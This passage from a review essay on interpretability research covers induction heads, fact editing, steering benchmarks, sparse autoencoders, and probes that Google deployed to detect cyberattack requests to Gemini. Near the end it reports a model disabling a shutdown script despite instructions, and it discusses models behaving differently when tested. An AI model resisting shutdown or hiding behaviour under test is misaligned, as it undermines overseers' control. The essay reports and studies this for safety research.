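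*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) covered three large machine learning conferences that the 2024 study had left out. A language model answered 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explaining models. By its count, 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate a practical effect, such as debugging a model or improving its performance, and 11% reported a study with human users. Among 108 papers from ACL in 2025, the figures were 86% and 20%. The language model recorded what the papers claimed without judging whether the claims were true. Its answers agreed with the researchers' own in 88% of 25 checks.

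Researchers commonly claim practical benefits but still rarely run tests with people. Such tests may be unnecessary for work on debugging, but they are needed when researchers promise to help doctors or customers.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. The method helped significantly according to 44% of them, and moderately according to another 32%. Yet 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% did not check whether it was correct. Most of that last group expected it to be correct because it matched what they already believed. An explanation that confirms a belief will feel helpful whether or not it is faithful. Only about one in six respondents worked in industry, so this survey has the same gap as the earlier one.

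### What other fields use

Calderon and Reichart (2025), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, compared the explanations that NLP researchers study with those in other fields. They searched Semantic Scholar with phrases such as "NLP interpretability" and kept 14,676 papers whose titles or abstracts contained suitable keywords. They then used Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, by relevance, field and type of explanation. They ran the model three times on each paper and took the majority answer.

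This left 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 1,495 came from NLP and other areas of computer science, and 514 came from other fields, including medicine, psychology, neuroscience and the social sciences. As a check, one of the two researchers annotated 100 papers by hand. Of the papers the model had labeled relevant, 96% were, and its labels for the kind of explanation matched the researcher's in 92% of cases.

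| Kind of explanation | Share of NLP papers | Share of papers in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, apart from LIME and SHAP | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| LIME and SHAP | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Explanations in words | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| Probes | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| Clustering | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Internal components (mechanistic interpretability) | 11.2% | 1.8% |

LIME and SHAP are popular software packages for feature attribution. Clustering here usually means grouping texts, much as Elman grouped words. The largest relative difference is in the last row, where 167 NLP papers explained internal components, compared with nine papers from all the other fields together.

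Calderon and Reichart give two reasons. First, people who do not develop models want to know how the input led to the output, and have little interest in the model's internals. Their needs differ by field. About two-thirds of the papers in medicine and psychology explained single decisions, which is what a patient or therapist needs, while three-quarters of those in neuroscience gave general accounts of a model. Neuroscientists were also more interested in internals, and 64% of their papers used probes, typically to relate a model's activations to recordings of brain activity.

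The second reason is convenience. LIME and SHAP are well documented and work with common data science tools, unlike most methods for studying internal components. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% of users chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. If convenience matters this much, the nine papers are poor evidence that other fields have no use for a model's internals, and the number might change with better tools.

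Large language models have made explanations in words more convenient, because a user can ask the model to explain itself. Among papers from other fields in 2023 and 2024, 49% of those that used a large language model included such explanations, compared with 6% of those that did not. Calderon and Reichart find this worrying, because people in other fields have adopted these explanations while researchers still dispute whether they are faithful.

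The comparison uses a researcher's field as a stand-in for their role. It treats NLP researchers as developers and everyone else as users, although a hospital researcher may well develop models, and it leaves out users who don't publish. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews studies of industry practitioners. Studies since 2023 have found practitioners adopting interpretability toolkits and adapting LIME and SHAP to highlight the features and outputs that matter most to their audience. So interpretability has users in industry, but the methods in these studies mostly explain outputs in terms of inputs.

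### Why so little of the work reaches practice

Orgad and colleagues partly blame the research community's incentives. Researchers can publish a new interpretability method without showing that it has any application, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat earlier ones on an accepted benchmark, but interpretability has no agreed measure of success, so a researcher can work for years without finding out whether a method is useful.

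Even researchers who aim for practical use often fall short of it. In 2025 the machine learning conference ICML hosted a workshop on actionable interpretability, and for 21.8% of the submitted papers at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. That is a high share for a workshop on this theme, though a single complaint was enough to count a paper, and nobody has published a comparable figure for other workshops. The lack of this complaint about the other papers doesn't show that their findings were useful.

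Many experiments also use small models and artificial tasks, so their findings may not carry over to the systems people use. Researchers often don't compare interpretability methods with simpler ones, and when they do, the simpler methods sometimes work better. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, found that prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Developers who already know how to write prompts therefore need a strong reason to learn a harder method.

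The harder method takes effort to learn because it requires specialised software and detailed knowledge of how the model works. Most methods also need access to the model's weights and activations. Companies usually keep these private for their strongest models, which raise the most safety concerns. Outside researchers therefore have to work on open models unless a developer gives them access to its private ones.

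Some respondents to the 2024 survey named similar problems. Forty-two people answered an optional question about what the field lacked, and a quarter of them mentioned a unified understanding. The next most common answers were practical usefulness, improvements to models and actionability. These goals can conflict, because years spent looking for general truths about language models may not help any developer, while repairing one company's model may teach researchers little that applies to others.

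Several respondents said interpretability shouldn't be judged by its effect on NLP at all. "It's cool! That's enough for me", wrote one, and another said, "Without it, we're not doing science". They objected that their field defines usefulness and progress too narrowly, in terms of performance. Mosbach and colleagues sympathised, and pointed out that robustness and fairness may matter more as language systems become part of daily life.

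The computer scientist David Bau made a different case for curiosity in 2025. He argued that researchers should not pursue only techniques with an obvious application, because nobody can yet tell which ones will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues partly accept this. The argument is still based on usefulness, and people can test it by tracking what came of early findings. Respondents who valued understanding for itself don't need that evidence, but they do need the explanations to be true. In a tenth of the answers about what was missing, respondents complained that the field has not agreed on reliable methods for checking whether explanations are true.

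## Findings about mechanisms that were used to build, edit or steer models

Bau's case for curiosity is easiest to check on findings old enough to have a track record of use. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues list better control of models and better network design among the field's goals in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), but judge that the field is still far from most of its goals. Orgad and colleagues are more hopeful, and give examples of work that developers have already used, including a copying mechanism in language models, a way of rewriting single facts, and steering. The papers that built on each finding are the best evidence of how much they owed to it.

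### How a transformer copies

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has a part called attention, which draws on earlier tokens and consists of several units called heads. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key for each earlier token. It then copies information mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

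In 2021 researchers at Anthropic found pairs of heads in small transformers that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text is "Harry Potter smiled. Harry" and each word is one token. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the one after it, so the activation at "Potter" records that "Harry" came before. In a later layer, a head at the final "Harry" matches it to that record and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. This later head, called an induction head, depends on the earlier head's output, which is why the researchers found induction heads in models with two layers but not in models with one.

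The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model never saw in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by a test on random tokens. When a random sequence repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and make the model more likely to predict it.

Olsson and colleagues also made the much bolder proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In 34 transformers they followed through training, induction heads appeared early, in the same short period when this measure improved sharply. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they described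 their case as circumstantial.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the removal test on somewhat larger models, using an artificial prediction task. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. So induction heads matter a great deal for tasks that resemble copying, but it is still uncertain how much they contribute to everything a large model does with its prompt.

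### What H3 and Mamba took from the finding

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, the state, and updating it at each token:

x<sub>i</sub> = A x<sub>i−1</sub> + B u<sub>i</sub>

y<sub>i</sub> = C x<sub>i</sub> + D u<sub>i</sub>

Here u is the input, x is the state and y is the output, and training determines the matrices A, B, C and D. These models did well on audio and other continuous signals, but in 2022 they were still clearly worse than transformers at predicting text.

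To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) gave small models two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They chose the tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the kind of ability they test explains most in-context learning. In the induction head task, a special marker appears once in a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". The last column below gives the perplexity of larger models trained on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

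| Model | Induction head task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded from the failures of the two older state space models that these could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens at different points in the text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part uses a matrix A to shift the state's contents by one place, turning [a, b, c] into [0, a, b], so that recent tokens stay available. Another part can hold an item for the rest of the text. The layer compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of these parts by other signals from the input. In the recall task, it can store "2" because the token before it was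 "a", and retrieve it when "a" appears again. The shifting part works much like the early head in a transformer.

The finding guided this design and supplied the test for it. The paper says the tasks motivated the layer, but it also credits other sources. The multiplications came from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention needs, and a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks had already used associative recall. The tasks were only a rough guide to performance on real text, since S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both but had worse perplexity.

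Mamba, a later state space model, was influenced less by the finding. Earlier state space models used the same matrices for every token, so they could not selectively keep some tokens and discard others. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made the matrices B and C depend on the current token, along with a quantity that controls how strongly the state changes. They call this selection, and write that it builds on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads".

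In selective copying, a model must remember certain tokens scattered at random intervals among irrelevant ones. The task is a variant of an older memory test and is unrelated to research on the internals of transformers. Replacing the fixed layer in a plain model with a selective one raised accuracy on the task from 18.3% to 97.0%. The induction head task mainly showed how well the new ability extended to longer strings. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on strings of 256 tokens, and Mamba still made no mistakes on strings of just over a million. No other model, including H3, coped with strings more than twice the training length, although memory limits kept the transformers from being tested beyond 16,384 tokens.

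Later accounts have simplified this history. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models and gives H3 as an example, which matches the H3 paper. Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced Mamba's selective updates. That claim is stronger than the Mamba paper's wording, and selective copying alone might have led to the same design. In both cases the designers borrowed the task that induction heads perform but not the circuit. Interpretability contributed a reason to think that this small task mattered for real language, and for H3 it seems to have been a good reason.

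A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a set of standard language tests, compared with 61.7% for a Pythia transformer with 6.9 billion parameters. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of the same size.

### Rewriting a single fact

The two main parts of a transformer layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part multiplies the token's activation by one matrix, applies a simple fixed function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, the 2021 paper behind the memory finding, Geva and colleagues described this as a lookup. Each row of the first matrix is a key, which responds to some pattern in the text. The matching row of the second matrix is its value, which makes certain next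 tokens more likely. The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this view to change what a model says about one subject. They first looked for where the model retrieves a fact, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in", added random noise to the subject's tokens until the model no longer answered "Rome", and then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring the feed-forward output in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, did the most to bring back "Rome".

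Their method, ROME, edits the second matrix of one of these layers, W. It treats the whole matrix as the memory, which differs slightly from the picture of separate rows. The key **k** is the list of numbers that enters W when the model reads the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. The new value **v** is an output, found by optimisation, that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris". ROME then replaces W with

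Ŵ = W + (**v** − W**k**)(C⁻¹**k**)ᵀ / (**k**ᵀC⁻¹**k**)

Multiplying Ŵ by **k** gives exactly **v**, so the new fact is stored. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a large sample of ordinary text. It keeps the layer's output for those keys as close as possible to what it was before the edit. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row.

A small example shows how the edit can affect other keys. Let **k** be (1, 0), let C be the identity matrix, and suppose W turns **k** into (2, 1) when the developer wants (0, 3). The formula adds (−2, 2) to the first column of W and leaves the second column unchanged. A key of (0, 1) still gives the same output, but a key of (1, 1) overlaps with **k**, so its output also changes by (−2, 2). If that key belonged to another Roman monument, the model might now place that monument in Paris too.

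On a collection of invented facts, ROME's edits usually held when the question was reworded, and they usually left similar subjects alone. The other methods tested, including fine-tuning, tended to fail one of these two tests. Going from Geva's finding to ROME looked like a clear success for interpretability, because researchers had found where a model keeps a fact and then changed the fact there.

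### Knowing where a fact is did not show where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing gives the strongest signal for a fact, as they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. The researchers could rewrite a fact by editing layers where tracing suggested it was not stored, and the strength of the signal barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer was a far better predictor, whatever the fact.

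They then changed the editing problem to see whether tracing would predict success better, for instance by erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Tracing results were related to success in only one variant, and even there the choice of layer mattered much more. One plausible reason is that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so an edit in any of several layers can affect the later layers that produce the answer.

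Hase and colleagues removed the reason for choosing a layer separately for each fact. The formula depends on treating a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps keys to values, and it still works whether or not tracing found the right layer.

Later work suggests that location can be informative for editing after all, if the researcher knows what the component at that location does. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguished methods that look for components with a large effect on the output, as tracing does, from methods that identify where the model looks up facts about a subject. Training only the lookup components gave edits that survived more changes in question format, were harder to reverse by retraining, and did less damage elsewhere.

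It is more doubtful whether developers should edit facts this way. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, if a model is edited to say that a footballer has moved clubs, its answer about which league the footballer plays in should change too. The editing methods often failed to make these further changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt scored best.

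*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found an even more basic problem: earlier tests had hidden the model's mistakes by supplying the correct words of the answer as it went along. When the model had to write the whole answer on its own, success fell from about 96% to 38.5%, and the methods broke down badly after a thousand successive edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes repeated edits safer by removing from each edit the component that would disturb the layer's response to other keys. This improves the method but doesn't show that it works better than putting the fact in the prompt.

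### Computing a direction and adding it

Steering makes no permanent change to the weights, so a developer can switch it on for one conversation and off for the next. The simplest way to find a direction, difference-in-means, needs a set of texts that express some concept and a set that do not. The researcher averages the activations for each set at one layer and subtracts:

**w** = mean of activations with the concept − mean of activations without it

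Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two texts about the sea give activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two texts about other things give (1, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and the difference is (3, 4). This difference has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length 1, **w** = (0.6, 0.8).

Now the model is answering a question about cooking, and its activation at some token is (2, 1). Adding 5**w** moves it to (5, 5), close to the average for texts about the sea, and the later layers use this new activation. The answer may now mention fish or sailors. Adding 20**w** would give (14, 17), far outside anything in the examples, and the model might well produce nonsense. The same direction also works as a detector. Multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in **w** and adding the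 products gives 2 before steering and 7 after adding 5**w**.

### AxBench

Many earlier papers had reported that steering works, but most tested only a few concepts and did not compare steering with prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatically generated labels for features in sparse autoencoders for these models. The 144 training examples for each concept combined texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to express it with ordinary answers from the Gemma models, which served as the contrast.

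To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and measured the result on the other five. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

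score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any mark makes the score zero, so a method can't win with answers that are full of the concept but ignore the question. For prompting, a language model wrote a short text telling Gemma to include the concept, and the researchers placed this text before the instruction.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) |
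|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer the models. ReFT-r1, a new method that Wu and colleagues trained to detect and steer at once, came fairly close on the smaller model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on that model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's did not improve. This makes steering less promising as an everyday tool, because better models follow prompts better and developers get that improvement without extra work. The prompting result held up when *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the test on the 9-billion-parameter model and got 1.079.

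In detecting a concept, by contrast, difference-in-means and probes did slightly better than asking a language model whether the concept was present. But a direction that recognises a concept well may be useless for making a model produce it, as with the linear probe.

The line between interpretability methods and ordinary ones is also less clear than the table suggests. AxBench counts LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline, but LoReFT learns changes to the model's activations and leaves its weights fixed. Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability findings inspired this family of methods. If they are right, interpretability research deserves some of the credit for LoReFT's result, the best after prompting, even though nobody reads an explanation when using the method.

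### Results since AxBench

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports more favourable results for methods that act on a model's activations or weights. Across 24 papers that compared them with prompting, these methods steered better in 75% of cases. The papers covered different behaviours and measured them in different ways, whereas AxBench tested every method on the same task, mostly bringing a concrete topic into an answer. Prompting is very good at that, but it may be worse at changing a tendency that the model has trouble controlling on request.

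Sparse autoencoders' poor score was partly due to bad labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the items by checking which ones became active on posts with particular tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with an item labelled "baseball" was then more likely to produce text about baseball. With these labels, and a strength chosen separately for each item, steering did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting has an advantage in models trained to follow prompts, and describe steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production. They think steering is more useful to researchers, who can use it to check whether an item's label is right.

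Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what prompting does to activations that steering does not. They gave a model the same response with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, while ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token. They therefore trained a small function that reads the current activation and decides how hard to push:

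new activation = **h** + α · max(0, **h**·**u** + b) · **z**

Here **h** is the activation, **z** is the steering direction and α is the overall strength. The method learns **u**, b and **z** during training. When **h**·**u** + b is negative, it does nothing at that token. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their best versions beat earlier steering methods and compare well with prompting on AxBench. They arrived at this better design by taking measurements inside a prompted model, which is itself a use of interpretability.

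That success does not hold once side effects are counted. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 23 methods, including this one, on 15 measures such as mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. No steering method produced more of the target concept than prompting without also doing more harm elsewhere. On Gemma-2-9B, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points but lowered scores on the normalised side-effect measures by an average of 0.12. With instructions in languages other than English, steering often still worked, but answers became less fluent and less relevant.

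Steering still has some advantages over prompting. A developer can increase its strength gradually, and it takes up no space in the prompt. It may also be harder for a user to undo. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained directions to suppress concepts in larger Gemma-3 models, and these directions resisted attacks that got past instructions in the prompt. This may matter more than the average score to a company worried about users who try to get its chatbot to break its rules. However, most of the comparisons use Gemma-2, which is small and dates from 2024, and the trend within AxBench suggests that prompting gains more than steering from a stronger model.

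Developers have mostly fixed faults without any of these tools. In 2025, for example, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. According to Potts, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI did not use any findings about the model's internals.

### Choosing what a robot learns from

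Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the training data. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), one of the examples given by Orgad and colleagues, did this for robots that learn by imitating recorded human demonstrations. Some demonstrations are clumsy, and others succeed in a way that the robot cannot copy reliably. Developers cannot always tell from watching the recordings which ones make the robot perform worse.

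Agia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Retraining the model without each example in turn would show each example's effect directly, but would take far too long. Influence functions instead use gradients, which measure how each weight affects the error and are also used in training. The researchers had a trained robot attempt its task repeatedly, recorded which attempts succeeded, and estimated how much each training demonstration had helped or hurt. They then removed the worst demonstrations and trained again.

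On a standard set of simulated tasks, robots trained on less than a third of the demonstrations matched the best published results, and experiments on real robots showed similar gains. The explanation is thin because it links a robot's failures to particular recordings but doesn't show what the network learned from them. The people who acted on it had also invented the method. But it let them identify recordings to remove, and they measured the result in completed tasks.

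## Google DeepMind's change from explaining models to solving safety problems

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations and how few features they used. The team found designs that scored better, but the scores did not measure what people could do with an autoencoder. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team he leads, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little in the first half of 2024.

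The researchers then tried using autoencoders to recognise when a chatbot's user is asking for help with something harmful, a task that people outside interpretability also want done. A linear probe, a much simpler tool, did it better. By the end of 2025 the team was no longer trying to completely explain neural networks, and instead chose a safety problem before choosing a method.

### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

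A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation **h** by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

probability = σ(**w**·**h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets b and the weights **w**. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, **w** is (1.5, −1) and b is −1. A request with the activation (2, 1) has a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the request is harmful. A request with the activation (0.5, 2) has a total of −2.25 and a probability of about 0.10. The developer picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the probe flags every request with a probability above it.

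A probe can also use a sparse autoencoder's items. The formula stays the same, but **h** becomes the list of how active each item is, and the researcher limits the probe to a few of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who published the team's comparison in March 2025, expected this limit to help with unfamiliar requests, because a probe that uses every number in the activation can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful items, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to do so.

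The researchers tested this on Gemma-2-9B, reading the activations at layer 20. The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless requests from another. The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests and turned others into harmless tasks, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in the text. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used disguises and harmless tasks that were not in the probes' training data.

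The researchers measured the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single item from an autoencoder could not properly separate even the training examples. About twenty items together could, and they also did well on new requests of the familiar kinds. They did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar kinds, where the researchers had expected them to have the advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

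Smith and colleagues could not tell why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right ones. They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar requests but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had probably lost relevant information.

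The autoencoder was more useful for checking the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the autoencoder's features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers looked at the examples and found that the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to look for question marks, so the comparison understates what the autoencoder contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults in other datasets without an autoencoder, by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

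Disappointing results from other groups also contributed to the team's change of course. Sparse autoencoders had done poorly in probing, in removing knowledge from models, and in steering, where AxBench found them far behind prompting. There were exceptions, including Bricken and colleagues' study of biological misuse, in which autoencoders had a slight advantage. But Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, tasks where they beat simple methods should be easier to find. They gave autoencoder research a lower priority and suggested that the whole field had invested too much in it. Nanda later described autoencoders as good for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

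### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

The score in this test does not depend on how common harmful requests are, but in a real product they are very rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them while flagging only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it flags 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. If a company blocked every flagged request, about eleven out of twelve blocked requests would be harmless.

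A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the harmful requests. The company could instead pass the flagged requests to a larger language model for a second check. The larger model would then read 1,090 requests instead of a million. If it cleared 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the harmful requests, about 50 false alarms and 85 harmful requests would remain flagged. These figures assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because they may well misclassify the same requests.

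### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to make probes good enough for a system of this kind. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The probes use activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already produces, so running them takes almost no extra computation. Having a second, equally capable language model read every request could double the cost of the service.

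The test examples included ordinary coding requests, harmless questions about security, attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and prompts of up to about a million tokens. The last column of the table is a weighted average of nine error rates. In this average, a false alarm on an ordinary request has ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless security question.

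| Detector | False alarms, ordinary coding requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | Harmful long prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, trained without long prompts | 0.7% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
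| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt | 0.7% | 25.5% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Plain linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The plain linear probe, the kind that had been nearly perfect on Gemma, missed almost every harmful request in a long prompt. It scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each, and the user has also pasted in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average is then almost exactly −1, which is what it would be without the request.

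The selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and reports the highest average, which in this example would be 4. Taking the highest value risks false alarms, because one odd passage is enough to trigger one in a very long harmless prompt. One of the other designs flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

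Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the better ones. It tried about 2,500 designs and reached an error of 2.53%. The differences between the best probes were not statistically significant.

The best probes performed about as well as the larger language models and cost over 10,000 times less to run. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe decided alone when its score was very low or very high, and Gemini judged the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total. The second check is still necessary, because a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million requests.

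Google has since added probes against cyberattacks to public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this. The published error rates come from the test sets, not from the deployed system. The work covered only one kind of misuse and only users' messages, not Gemini's replies. It did little to stop attackers who adapt to the detector.

This is one of the clearest practical results in the field, because Google's engineers deployed a tool from interpretability research after a comparison with the obvious alternative, prompting a language model. But the tool outputs a score without a reason, and nobody needed to understand Gemini any better to use it.

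### Problems first, methods second

In September 2025 Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described what the team was doing instead in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and called on others to join in. Their main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well. They want research that will be useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five.

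Under this approach, a project starts from an intermediate goal, called a North Star, such as preventing models from acting differently when they are being tested. Nobody can yet study the future models that matter most, so the researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable job on a current model where success would be evidence of progress. Their main example is Anthropic's use of steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. A proxy task can also be a test of understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

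Nanda and colleagues also want researchers to begin with the simplest method and add complexity only when it fails. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown, which looked like an attempt to preserve itself. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, since Palisade, a research group that repeated the experiment, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.

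The team gave up on complete explanations for several reasons. Models now work through long chains of reasoning and use other software along the way, which most interpretability methods handle poorly. Autoencoders leave out part of every activation, and the error shows no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others may compensate, which hides what the first one did. Nanda and colleagues still accept that someone should try for a complete explanation, as "one bet among several".

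The team acknowledges that its approach has a weakness too, since researchers can succeed at a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. A lie detector that only recognised written admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a test but miss any serious deception. Choosing a good proxy task therefore takes as much judgement as choosing a good theory. The team also says that much of its current work is not mechanistic interpretability, so successes in that work are not evidence for the older programme. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar turn towards near-term safety work at Anthropic.

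### A scan for AI models

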